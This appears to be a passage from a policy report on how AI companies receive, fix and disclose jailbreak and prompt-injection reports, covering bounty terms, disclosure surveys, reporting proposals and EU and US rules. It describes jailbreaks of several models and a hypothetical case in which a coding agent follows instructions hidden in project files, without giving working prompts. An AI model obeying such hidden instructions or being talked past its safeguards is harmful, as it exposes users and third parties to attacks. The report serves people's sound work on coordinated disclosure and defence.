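Stating the repair as a rate is more honest than calling the flaw fixed. Anthropic also disclosed that the classifier blocks more harmless coding requests. But the announcement doesn't give the number of trials or variants behind the figure, so readers can't calculate a confidence interval. Anthropic adds that the technique may still yield some information in the remaining cases, but not enough detail to help an attacker. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both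 were extraordinarily strong. This outside check is useful, although the public has only Anthropic's summary of it.

How fully the flaw was fixed also depends on whether it is defined by technique or by result. Anthropic nearly stopped the technique from working on Fable 5, but the result may have changed less, because Fable 5 passes blocked requests to Claude Opus 4.8, one of the models that could find the same vulnerabilities. Unless Opus 4.8's own safeguards intervene, the user may get a similar answer. This fits Anthropic's aim of blocking only what other models can't do.

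A complete fix may not have been desirable. Willison (2026) quotes an argument that the prompts worked because they were defensive requests, and that removing the capability would make the model worse at fixing bugs and checking patches. Anthropic's classifier interferes with routine debugging, which seems to support this argument to some extent.

On the draft 0-to-4 severity scale that Anthropic published after the episode, a jailbreak scores 0 if it gives an attacker nothing beyond what existing tools provide. In one of the company's examples, a jailbreak that got a model to discover Log4Shell would have been serious in December 2021 but would score 0 today, because every scanner detects that flaw. A jailbreak can therefore stop mattering without anyone fixing it. A developer that closes a report for this reason should say so, because it would be untrue to call the jailbreak "fixed".

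### Other disputed reports

Developers rejected or resolved other jailbreak reports in ways that outsiders could not easily check. Shortly after Fable 5's release, a jailbreaker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have bypassed its safeguards. Anthropic replied that this was not a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* describes the public evidence as disputed. The claim's effect is also uncertain. Hall blames it for the government's order, but Anthropic, which dealt with the government directly, points to Amazon's report.

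In the GPT-5.5 case, OpenAI accepted the finding and updated its safeguards several times, but AISI could not verify the final version because the one it received had a configuration problem. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI says it reproduces reported jailbreaks, mitigates them and tests again. Customers have to rely on the developer's account of the result unless an outside party tests the version they use.

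A finder can conclude little from a single retest, as an anonymous finder's article, *Training Data Vomit* (2026), shows. The writer told Google that an input made Gemini release what looked like training data. Google closed the report as "Intended Behavior", and the input later stopped working. The writer takes this as proof of a silent fix. Google may have fixed the flaw, but a routine model update could have had the same effect. The article is also unreliable on timing. It says the fix came almost immediately after the report but also describes gradual improvement, and it includes a timeline labeled as satire.

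None of these developers has publicly dismissed a jailbreak as a duplicate of one it already knew about internally, but there may be cases that were never made public. Anthropic's Model Safety Bug Bounty bars participants from disclosing any jailbreak, even a resolved one, without Anthropic's consent. A participant whose technique Anthropic judged not to be novel therefore could not publish it to contest the decision.

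### Withholding details

Waiting for a fix before publishing full details works badly if no complete fix will ever exist. A published jailbreak may keep working at a low rate for as long as the model is in use, and anyone can copy it without technical skill. Some outputs, such as instructions for making a weapon, remain dangerous after the developer has blocked the prompt that produced them. Anthropic's draft scale reflects the value of secrecy by giving a technique the maximum score for discoverability if it is public and zero if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential.

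But secrecy can leave other developers exposed. If Ines's disguise also gets past a competitor's filter, Larkfield's repair protects only Larkfield's customers, and the competitor can't test for a technique nobody has told it about. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* asks finders to report a flaw that affects several AI services to each organisation separately. Yet Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that the confidentiality terms of Anthropic's and OpenAI's jailbreak bounties leave it unclear whether a participant may do so. Secrecy also prevents independent researchers from checking a repair.

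Long delays are possible even outside those bounties. 0DIN lists one jailbreak, affecting eight models from five developers, as disclosed on 15 July 2025 and published on 27 July 2026, more than a year later. The February 2026 record mentioned above was published after three days. 0DIN rated both as low severity, so severity alone doesn't explain the difference. The models' developers may have known about the first jailbreak for more than a year before the public did.

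CERT/CC chose earlier publication for the two jailbreaks that affected many services. It notified most of the developers on 6 March 2025 and published a description of both techniques 50 days later. By then only DeepSeek had supplied a statement for the notice, calling the matter a "traditional jailbreak attack" and not an architectural vulnerability. CERT/CC recorded DeepSeek's status for one jailbreak as "Not Affected", although it also listed DeepSeek among the services on which that jailbreak worked. It reported that various vendors had changed their services to prevent the jailbreak, but listed the status of the other six companies as unknown. Customers therefore could not tell from the notice whether a particular service had fixed the problem.

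Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a compromise in which finders would keep full prompts and harmful outputs confidential, but could describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period. Finders could also tell governments and other affected developers. Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 already allows much of this. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, it requires no non-disclosure agreement and lets finders publish once they have coordinated the timing. It also lets them report the same jailbreak elsewhere.

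This approach is better than full publication or indefinite silence, provided the general description is detailed enough to be useful. For Ines's jailbreak, Larkfield could name the affected model versions, the safeguard that failed and the kind of harm, and give the success rates before and after the fix with the number of trials. It could also say whether other developers had received the details. An attacker would learn that a weakness existed but would still have to find the disguise. Customers could decide whether a remaining success rate of 3%, possibly as high as 8.5%, was low enough for the work they gave the agent.

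## Policies, laws and shared reporting systems for AI flaws

Ines and Larkfield could argue about success rates only because Larkfield had accepted her report. Some AI companies would have rejected it, and others have no address to send it to. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined 264 companies that build AI products and found no way to report a vulnerability to 96 of them (36%). Only 48 (18%) mentioned AI flaws in their disclosure policies.

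### What AI companies' policies cover

Piao and colleagues took the companies from product lists published by Gartner, a technology research firm, and left out businesses that only install a chatbot on their website. They searched security.txt files, bounty platforms and the web for each company's policy, then sorted the text of the 168 policies they found by topic. For the 48 that mention AI flaws, they also recorded which types of flaw each company accepts and used archived copies to trace changes since 2018. They last revised the study in January 2026.

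| Group | Companies | Approach to AI flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Proactive | 46 (17%) | They explain which AI flaws they accept, or offer a separate channel for them |
| Silent | 115 (44%) | They take security reports but do not mention AI flaws |
| Restrictive | 103 (39%) | 96 have no reporting channel at all, and 7 refuse reports about AI |

"Restrictive" is a harsh name for companies that have no reporting channel. Many are probably young firms that put growth ahead of security processes, as Piao and colleagues suggest. A start-up that has never thought about disclosure needs a contact address, but Tripadvisor chose to declare attacks on its AI systems ineligible.

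A company may fix AI flaws even if its policy doesn't mention them. The coding tool company Cursor, for example, repaired a prompt injection flaw that let attackers run code, although its policy doesn't mention such flaws. The 18% is therefore the share of companies that tell finders their position on AI flaws. The share willing to fix one is probably higher, but the researchers read policies and did not test how companies respond.

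Among companies that do mention AI flaws, acceptance depends heavily on the type.

| Type of flaw | Policies that accept it | Policies that exclude it |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a private model) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucinations (made-up answers) | 1 | 6 |

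The numbers are small, but it makes sense that companies readily accept a flaw that breaks a familiar security rule and often exclude one that only makes the model give a bad answer. It therefore helps a finder to state the consequence first. "The agent ran a command without approval" is harder to reject than "I jailbroke the agent", even if both describe the same event.

Policies that mention AI flaws also tend to be more complete. Two-thirds of them include a safe harbour, compared with 18% of the others, and 65% commit to a response time, compared with 31%. But they are only slightly more likely to have a section on public disclosure (56% compared with 50%). A finder who reads one of these policies is therefore more likely to learn that the company won't sue her than to learn when she may publish. The researchers tracked 15 topics, which did not include duplicates or retests.

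### Four companies' rules for outside reports

Piao and colleagues place Anthropic, Google and Microsoft among nine "active supporters" of AI reports. They put OpenAI in a group that sends reports of model problems to a separate channel without offering a reward. That description of OpenAI is out of date, because their policy data end in August 2025 and OpenAI opened its Safety Bug Bounty on 25 March 2026. The new programme accepts some abuse and safety problems that are not security vulnerabilities. According to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*, staff may move reports between this programme and OpenAI's security bounty, so a report sent to the wrong one may still be considered.

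The table sets out the four companies' main rules, including those from earlier sections.

| Company | Model flaws it accepts | When a finder may publish | Reports of known issues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Universal jailbreaks, from approved participants; cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, from anyone | Model safety bounty: only with consent, even after a fix. Cyber programme: after agreeing on the timing | It may close a Claude Code report as a duplicate if a planned fix would cover it |
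| OpenAI | Prompt injections that hijack an agent; biological jailbreaks, from approved participants | Biological bounty: a non-disclosure agreement covers all findings | Bugcrowd's terms rule out a reward unless OpenAI's own rules differ |
| Google | Some prompt attacks, but not jailbreaks | Finders may ask, and Google may refuse | Its older guidance covers flaws that another finder reported first |
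| Microsoft | AI flaws that it ranks in a separate severity table | After a fix, but finders must withhold dangerous details for 30 more days | The first outside finder can earn the full reward |

Anthropic applies different rules to similar flaws. Its cyber programme for Fable 5 is open to anyone, while someone who finds a jailbreak for biological weapons must join the confidential bounty. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure, since Anthropic opened the cyber programme after the US government's action over Fable 5. The danger of biological weapons is a good reason to keep prompts and answers secret, but a weaker reason to stop a finder from ever mentioning that a jailbreak existed and that Anthropic fixed it.

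Piao and colleagues quote Google's two reasons for excluding jailbreaks, which are that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that fully preventing jailbreaks may be "completely infeasible". The first reason is sound if a user gets a chatbot to swear, but not if the answer would help the user hurt someone else. Google instead directs people to feedback buttons in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these buttons and received no acknowledgement, and they found no way to follow up a report or explain how the jailbreak worked.

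Testing for harmful answers usually breaks a developer's usage policy, and a safe harbour (a promise not to sue) may not protect the tester if the developer's security policy excludes jailbreaks. Finders can also wait a long time for a reply. In the ShadowLeak case, OpenAI acknowledged the flaw 76 days after Bugcrowd passed on the report.

### The same companies as finders

Some of these companies give themselves more freedom to disclose flaws than they give outside researchers. Anthropic sets deadlines for other developers, but participants in its model safety bounty cannot set one for Anthropic. Google Project Zero can publish an unfixed Google flaw after 90 days, while an outsider in Google's bounty programme needs permission to publish one.

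Microsoft is more consistent, since neither its bounty terms nor its definition of coordinated disclosure provides for a deadline.

Two reasons help explain the difference at Anthropic and Google. A bounty pays a finder to cooperate, whereas an open-source maintainer has made no such agreement. Deadlines also suit ordinary code better than jailbreaks, which may have no complete fix. But neither reason justifies giving a company an unlimited veto over a general account of a flaw it has already repaired. Anthropic's cyber programme suggests that a company can give up the veto and still coordinate the timing of disclosure.

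### CERT/CC's lessons and the case for standard reports

CERT/CC tried to handle AI flaws through ordinary vulnerability coordination before the current proposals appeared. In 2024, its staff published lessons from machine-learning cases, which Longpre and colleagues cite as background to FLARE-AI. Longpre and colleagues describe familiar obstacles, such as hidden model versions and developers that don't share reports with each other.

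In 2025 Longpre and others proposed standard flaw reports, disclosure programmes for AI flaws and legal protection for researchers. Under these proposals, when Ines first wrote to Larkfield, she would state the model version, how she accessed it and which rule it broke, in a form that other developers could also use. Larkfield would have a channel for safety problems as well as security ones and would promise not to take legal action over good-faith tests, though it could still disagree with her.

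### An independent panel

The Coordinated Flaw Disclosure framework, which Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee published in 2024, adds an independent panel that decides when a developer disputes a reported flaw. The developer first publishes a model card, a document describing what the model is for and what it should do. A finder then submits statistical evidence that the model behaves otherwise.

Suppose Larkfield states in its model card that its model ignores instructions hidden in project files, and Ines shows that the model followed them in 62 of 100 trials. Larkfield could no longer close her report as expected behaviour on its own, because the panel would compare her evidence with the card. However, this would give Larkfield an incentive to promise little in the card, and a vague card would weaken the process.

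Organisers tested this approach at the DEF CON 32 hacker conference in 2024. Participants received model cards, filed reports through a dedicated platform and could take disputes to a panel. Longpre and colleagues consider this evidence that structured outside testing can work at scale. But it was only one event, and it cannot show whether a company would accept a panel's ruling about a product it sells.

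A panel could also settle arguments over internal duplicates if Larkfield let it read the private ticket. The panel would then judge the developer's records as well as flaws, and Larkfield would need to agree to that in advance.

### FLARE-AI

FLARE-AI is an open-source reporting form that can send one report to many organisations. Longpre and colleagues designed it after comparing 12 reporting systems and consulting 49 experts from 32 organisations, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Only three of the 12 systems allowed anonymous reports. The number of fields ranged from seven on OpenAI's Bugcrowd form to 53 on a form run by MITRE.

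FLARE-AI's form has eight steps and begins with three yes-or-no questions:

- Has the flaw already caused harm?
- Could someone with bad intentions use it?
- Does it involve child sexual abuse material?

The first two answers on the form determine which questions follow. Six fields are required, and the longest version has 30. If the answer to the third question is yes, the form directs the user to the proper authorities and does not accept a report, because even possessing the evidence may be a crime.

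After completing the form, the finder can download the report or send it to developers, databases and coordinators such as CERT/CC. The form suggests recipients based on the affected system. It also produces a version that other organisations' software can read, so they don't have to retype it. By default, FLARE-AI keeps no copy on its own servers.

This would let Ines file one form instead of several if her jailbreak also worked on a competitor's model. Sending a copy to CERT/CC would also give her an independent record of what she reported and when. That record would prevent a later argument about what her report contained, though it could not prove what Larkfield's staff had known earlier.

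Security researchers tested early versions of the form by reporting real flaws they had previously found. They pointed out ambiguous terms and questions that lacked an "unknown" option, and the designers improved the form in response. The tests did not measure whether the form leads to more reports or faster repairs, which Longpre and colleagues leave to future research. Barton-Cooper and Gleave call the project early-stage and dependent on developers' cooperation.

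### A clearinghouse for jailbreaks

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to make some changes immediately and create a shared organisation later. They ask each developer to narrow its confidentiality terms and accept jailbreak reports all year. Some bounties run for only a month or two and cover a single product or type of attack. They also want developers to share jailbreaks and defences through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members have already agreed to exchange such information.

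Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that each company publish its criteria for rating the severity of reports in enough detail for an outside expert to apply them. Ideally, a finder could also appeal a rating to an independent expert. If the company overruled that expert, its leaders would have to sign off on the decision and the company would include it in published totals. The same process would work just as well for decisions about whether a report is a duplicate. It would be cheaper than creating a new institution, and the totals would reveal a company that routinely overruled the experts.

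The later organisation would work much as CERT/CC does for software. It would receive jailbreak reports, grade them by one standard and notify every affected developer under a limited embargo. When the embargo ended, it would help the finder publish and would pay them a bounty from developers' contributions. It would also publish how many jailbreaks each model had and how long developers took to fix them.

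If such a clearinghouse had existed when Ines found her jailbreak, Larkfield could not have kept the jailbreak from competitors or delayed its publication indefinitely. The clearinghouse would first need to decide what counts as one jailbreak, because its published totals would depend on that definition.

Both authors have a stake in the matter. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers, and Barton-Cooper has had trouble reporting jailbreaks himself. They know the problem well from experience, but developers may remember the same exchanges differently.

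### Objections to wider reporting

More reports mean more work for the people who triage them. *Policy Pulse* cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that about 1,500 high-severity or critical CVEs became public in June 2026, more than 3.5 times the previous monthly record. Some open-source maintainers have asked Anthropic to slow down its reports. A form that sends each report to many recipients could add to that work. If 1,000 finders each sent one report to ten recipients, triage staff would receive 10,000 copies, though some of those recipients would otherwise not have learned of a flaw that affected them.

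Comparing reports centrally could remove some of the repetition. CISA already checks new reports against existing ones to identify duplicates, according to its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program*. In July 2026 the White House announced Gold Eagle, a voluntary clearinghouse meant to reduce duplicate scanning and help participants decide which patches to distribute first. It serves open-source projects and operators of critical infrastructure, so it may not help with jailbreaks. Neither system can match a report to a flaw already in a developer's internal records unless the developer shares them.

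A clearinghouse also needs money for staff, experts and bounties. Developers have the money, but a clearinghouse that depends on them may hesitate to publish figures that embarrass them. Longpre and colleagues add that large companies can connect their systems to a shared format more easily than small ones.

Liability may make developers reluctant to take part. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a written record of a model's risks could later help someone prove negligence. A company may therefore prefer not to acknowledge a jailbreak report. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI, then called xAI, about a universal jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. The company may have feared a lawsuit, but it may instead have been understaffed or poorly organised. Whatever the reason, a dated copy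 at a clearinghouse would make any report harder to ignore.

Shared systems also create new opportunities for misuse. A store of working jailbreaks would attract thieves, and someone could flood developers with false reports. FLARE-AI reduces the risk of theft by not storing reports, but each recipient still has a copy. Barton-Cooper and Gleave's clearinghouse would check the identity of everyone who submits a jailbreak. That would discourage some abuse, but it would also exclude finders who want to remain anonymous.

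These objections apply more to some proposals than to others. A company can adopt a published grading standard, a safe harbour and an appeals process on its own, and none of them requires a central store of dangerous prompts. The clearinghouse offers more, particularly when a jailbreak affects several developers, but it needs money, secure storage and broad participation to be of much use.

### The July 2026 government guidance

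The guidance that CISA and its partner agencies published on 15 July 2026 is for software makers and online service providers, so it covers both hosted and installed AI products. It is advice that companies are not legally required to follow. *Policy Pulse* also notes that a recommended safe harbour does not change anti-hacking laws, and a prosecutor could still charge a researcher under them.

The agencies recommend assigning CVE IDs both to vulnerabilities that a developer's own staff find and to those that outsiders report. They do not mention internal duplicates (flaws that staff had already found when an outsider reported them), but under this recommendation such a flaw would get an ID whoever found it first. OpenAI's policy on CVE IDs is narrower than the agencies recommend.

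In July 2026 the network equipment company Cisco began grouping related bugs that share a type of weakness under a single "umbrella" CVE ID, *Policy Pulse* reports. This saves work when many reports arrive at once. But if one of the fixes for the grouped bugs fails, customers may struggle to tell from the ID which flaw remains.

CISA and its partners advise checking fixes before release, but they give no procedure or deadline for fixes that fail afterwards. They also advise developers to publish time frames for repairs and give researchers regular updates, which would make it easier to notice when a second repair stalls.

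The agencies list "repeatedly accessing the system" among the activities a developer may prohibit. This restriction is reasonable when a researcher has broken into a company's server and needs only one visit to prove it. But Ines needs hundreds of attempts to measure whether a jailbreak still works. An AI developer that copied this wording without an exception could forbid the retest that would show whether its repair had worked.

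### Which AI products the Cyber Resilience Act covers

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security rules for "products with digital elements", meaning hardware and software sold in the EU. Most of its obligations apply from 11 December 2027, but the duty to report attacks began on 11 September 2026. This duty also covers products already on the market (Jones Day, 2026).

Whether the Act covers an AI product depends on whether the company supplies software for the customer to run. Under the European Commission's non-binding guidance of July 2026, as summarised in Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), the Act covers software that users download or install, but usually not software they only reach remotely. However, it does cover remote processing if the product's maker is responsible for developing it and the product needs it to perform one of its functions.

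The table applies these rules to common AI products. The answers are inferences from the Act's explanatory text and the guidance, not rulings by a regulator.

| AI product | Does the Act cover it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Coding agent that users install | Yes | It runs on the user's computer |
| The agent developer's own model on its servers | Probably, as part of the agent | The agent cannot work without it |
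| Another company's model that the agent uses | Probably not, as part of the agent | The agent's developer is not responsible for designing it |
| Chatbot available only on a website | Usually not | Users receive no software to run |
| Chatbot app for a phone | Yes, probably including the developer's servers that it needs | The Act gives a similar example of an app that relies on its maker's service |
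| Free open-weight model | Probably not, if it counts as open-source software and its developer does not make money from it | The Act exempts open-source software that its maker does not monetise |

The same model flaw could therefore fall under the Act when people use a chatbot through an app but not when they use it on a website. A separate EU law, Directive 2022/2555, covers medium-sized and large cloud providers, so some hosted services outside the Act are still regulated.

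### What starts the 24-hour and 72-hour limits

The Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to notify the authorities when they become aware that attackers are actively exploiting a vulnerability in their product, not whenever they find a flaw. They must also report severe incidents that affect the product's security. *CRA Reporting* (Brombach, 2026) quotes the definition of an actively exploited vulnerability, which requires "reliable evidence" that a malicious actor has abused the flaw in a system without the owner's permission.

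According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page on reporting, a manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of an exploited vulnerability or severe incident, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. For an exploited vulnerability, a final report is due no later than 14 days after a fix or other corrective measure becomes available. For a severe incident, it is due within a month. ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026) counts that month from the 72-hour notification.

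Suppose Larkfield sells its agent in the EU. Ines's report on 1 March does not trigger the reporting deadlines, because she tested the flaw on her own computer and is not a malicious actor. At 10:00 on 3 March, Larkfield's staff confirm that an attacker has used the flaw against a customer. The early warning is due by 10:00 on 4 March and the fuller notification by 10:00 on 6 March. If Larkfield releases a fix on 10 April, its final report is due by 24 April.

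The manufacturer reports through an online platform that went live in September (Markovic, 2026, *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*). The report goes to a national incident response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The national team normally passes it to its counterparts in other EU countries where the product is available. The article Brombach quotes requires only notice to the authorities, although he describes this as a public report. Larkfield would still need an advisory to tell the public what was wrong and what to do.

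Sharing details of an unfixed flaw with many national teams is risky because, as CISA and its partners warn, an embargo is more likely to leak as more people join it. The EU rules partly address this by allowing the national team that first receives a report to delay sharing it in exceptional circumstances, if it has good security reasons.

### How the reporting duty applies to duplicates and failed fixes

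An internal duplicate doesn't change whether the EU reporting duty applies. Larkfield must report the flaw under this duty only if attackers are exploiting it, regardless of how many people have found it or whether its own staff or Ines found it first.

The internal ticket could still matter to a regulator. According to the unofficial guide cyberresilienceact.eu, the Commission considers a manufacturer aware once an initial assessment makes it reasonably certain. The reporting platform does not yet record when a manufacturer became aware of an exploited vulnerability, so the company must be able to show this from its own records. If Larkfield's November ticket included convincing evidence of an attack, the 24-hour reporting period would have begun in November. Citing the ticket to prove that it knew before Ines could therefore also show that Larkfield missed the legal deadline.

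ENISA does not list a failed fix as a separate event that manufacturers must report, so a failed fix with no known attacks would not trigger the reporting duty. But suppose Larkfield releases its fix on 10 April, sends its final report on 24 April and learns on 20 May that attackers are exploiting the same flaw in the repaired version. The flaw would still meet the definition of an actively exploited vulnerability. Neither ENISA's instructions nor the European Commission page explains whether Larkfield should open a new report or correct the old one. The safest course would be to send a new early warning by 21 May that refers to the earlier report, since the authorities would otherwise still believe that the April fix had worked.
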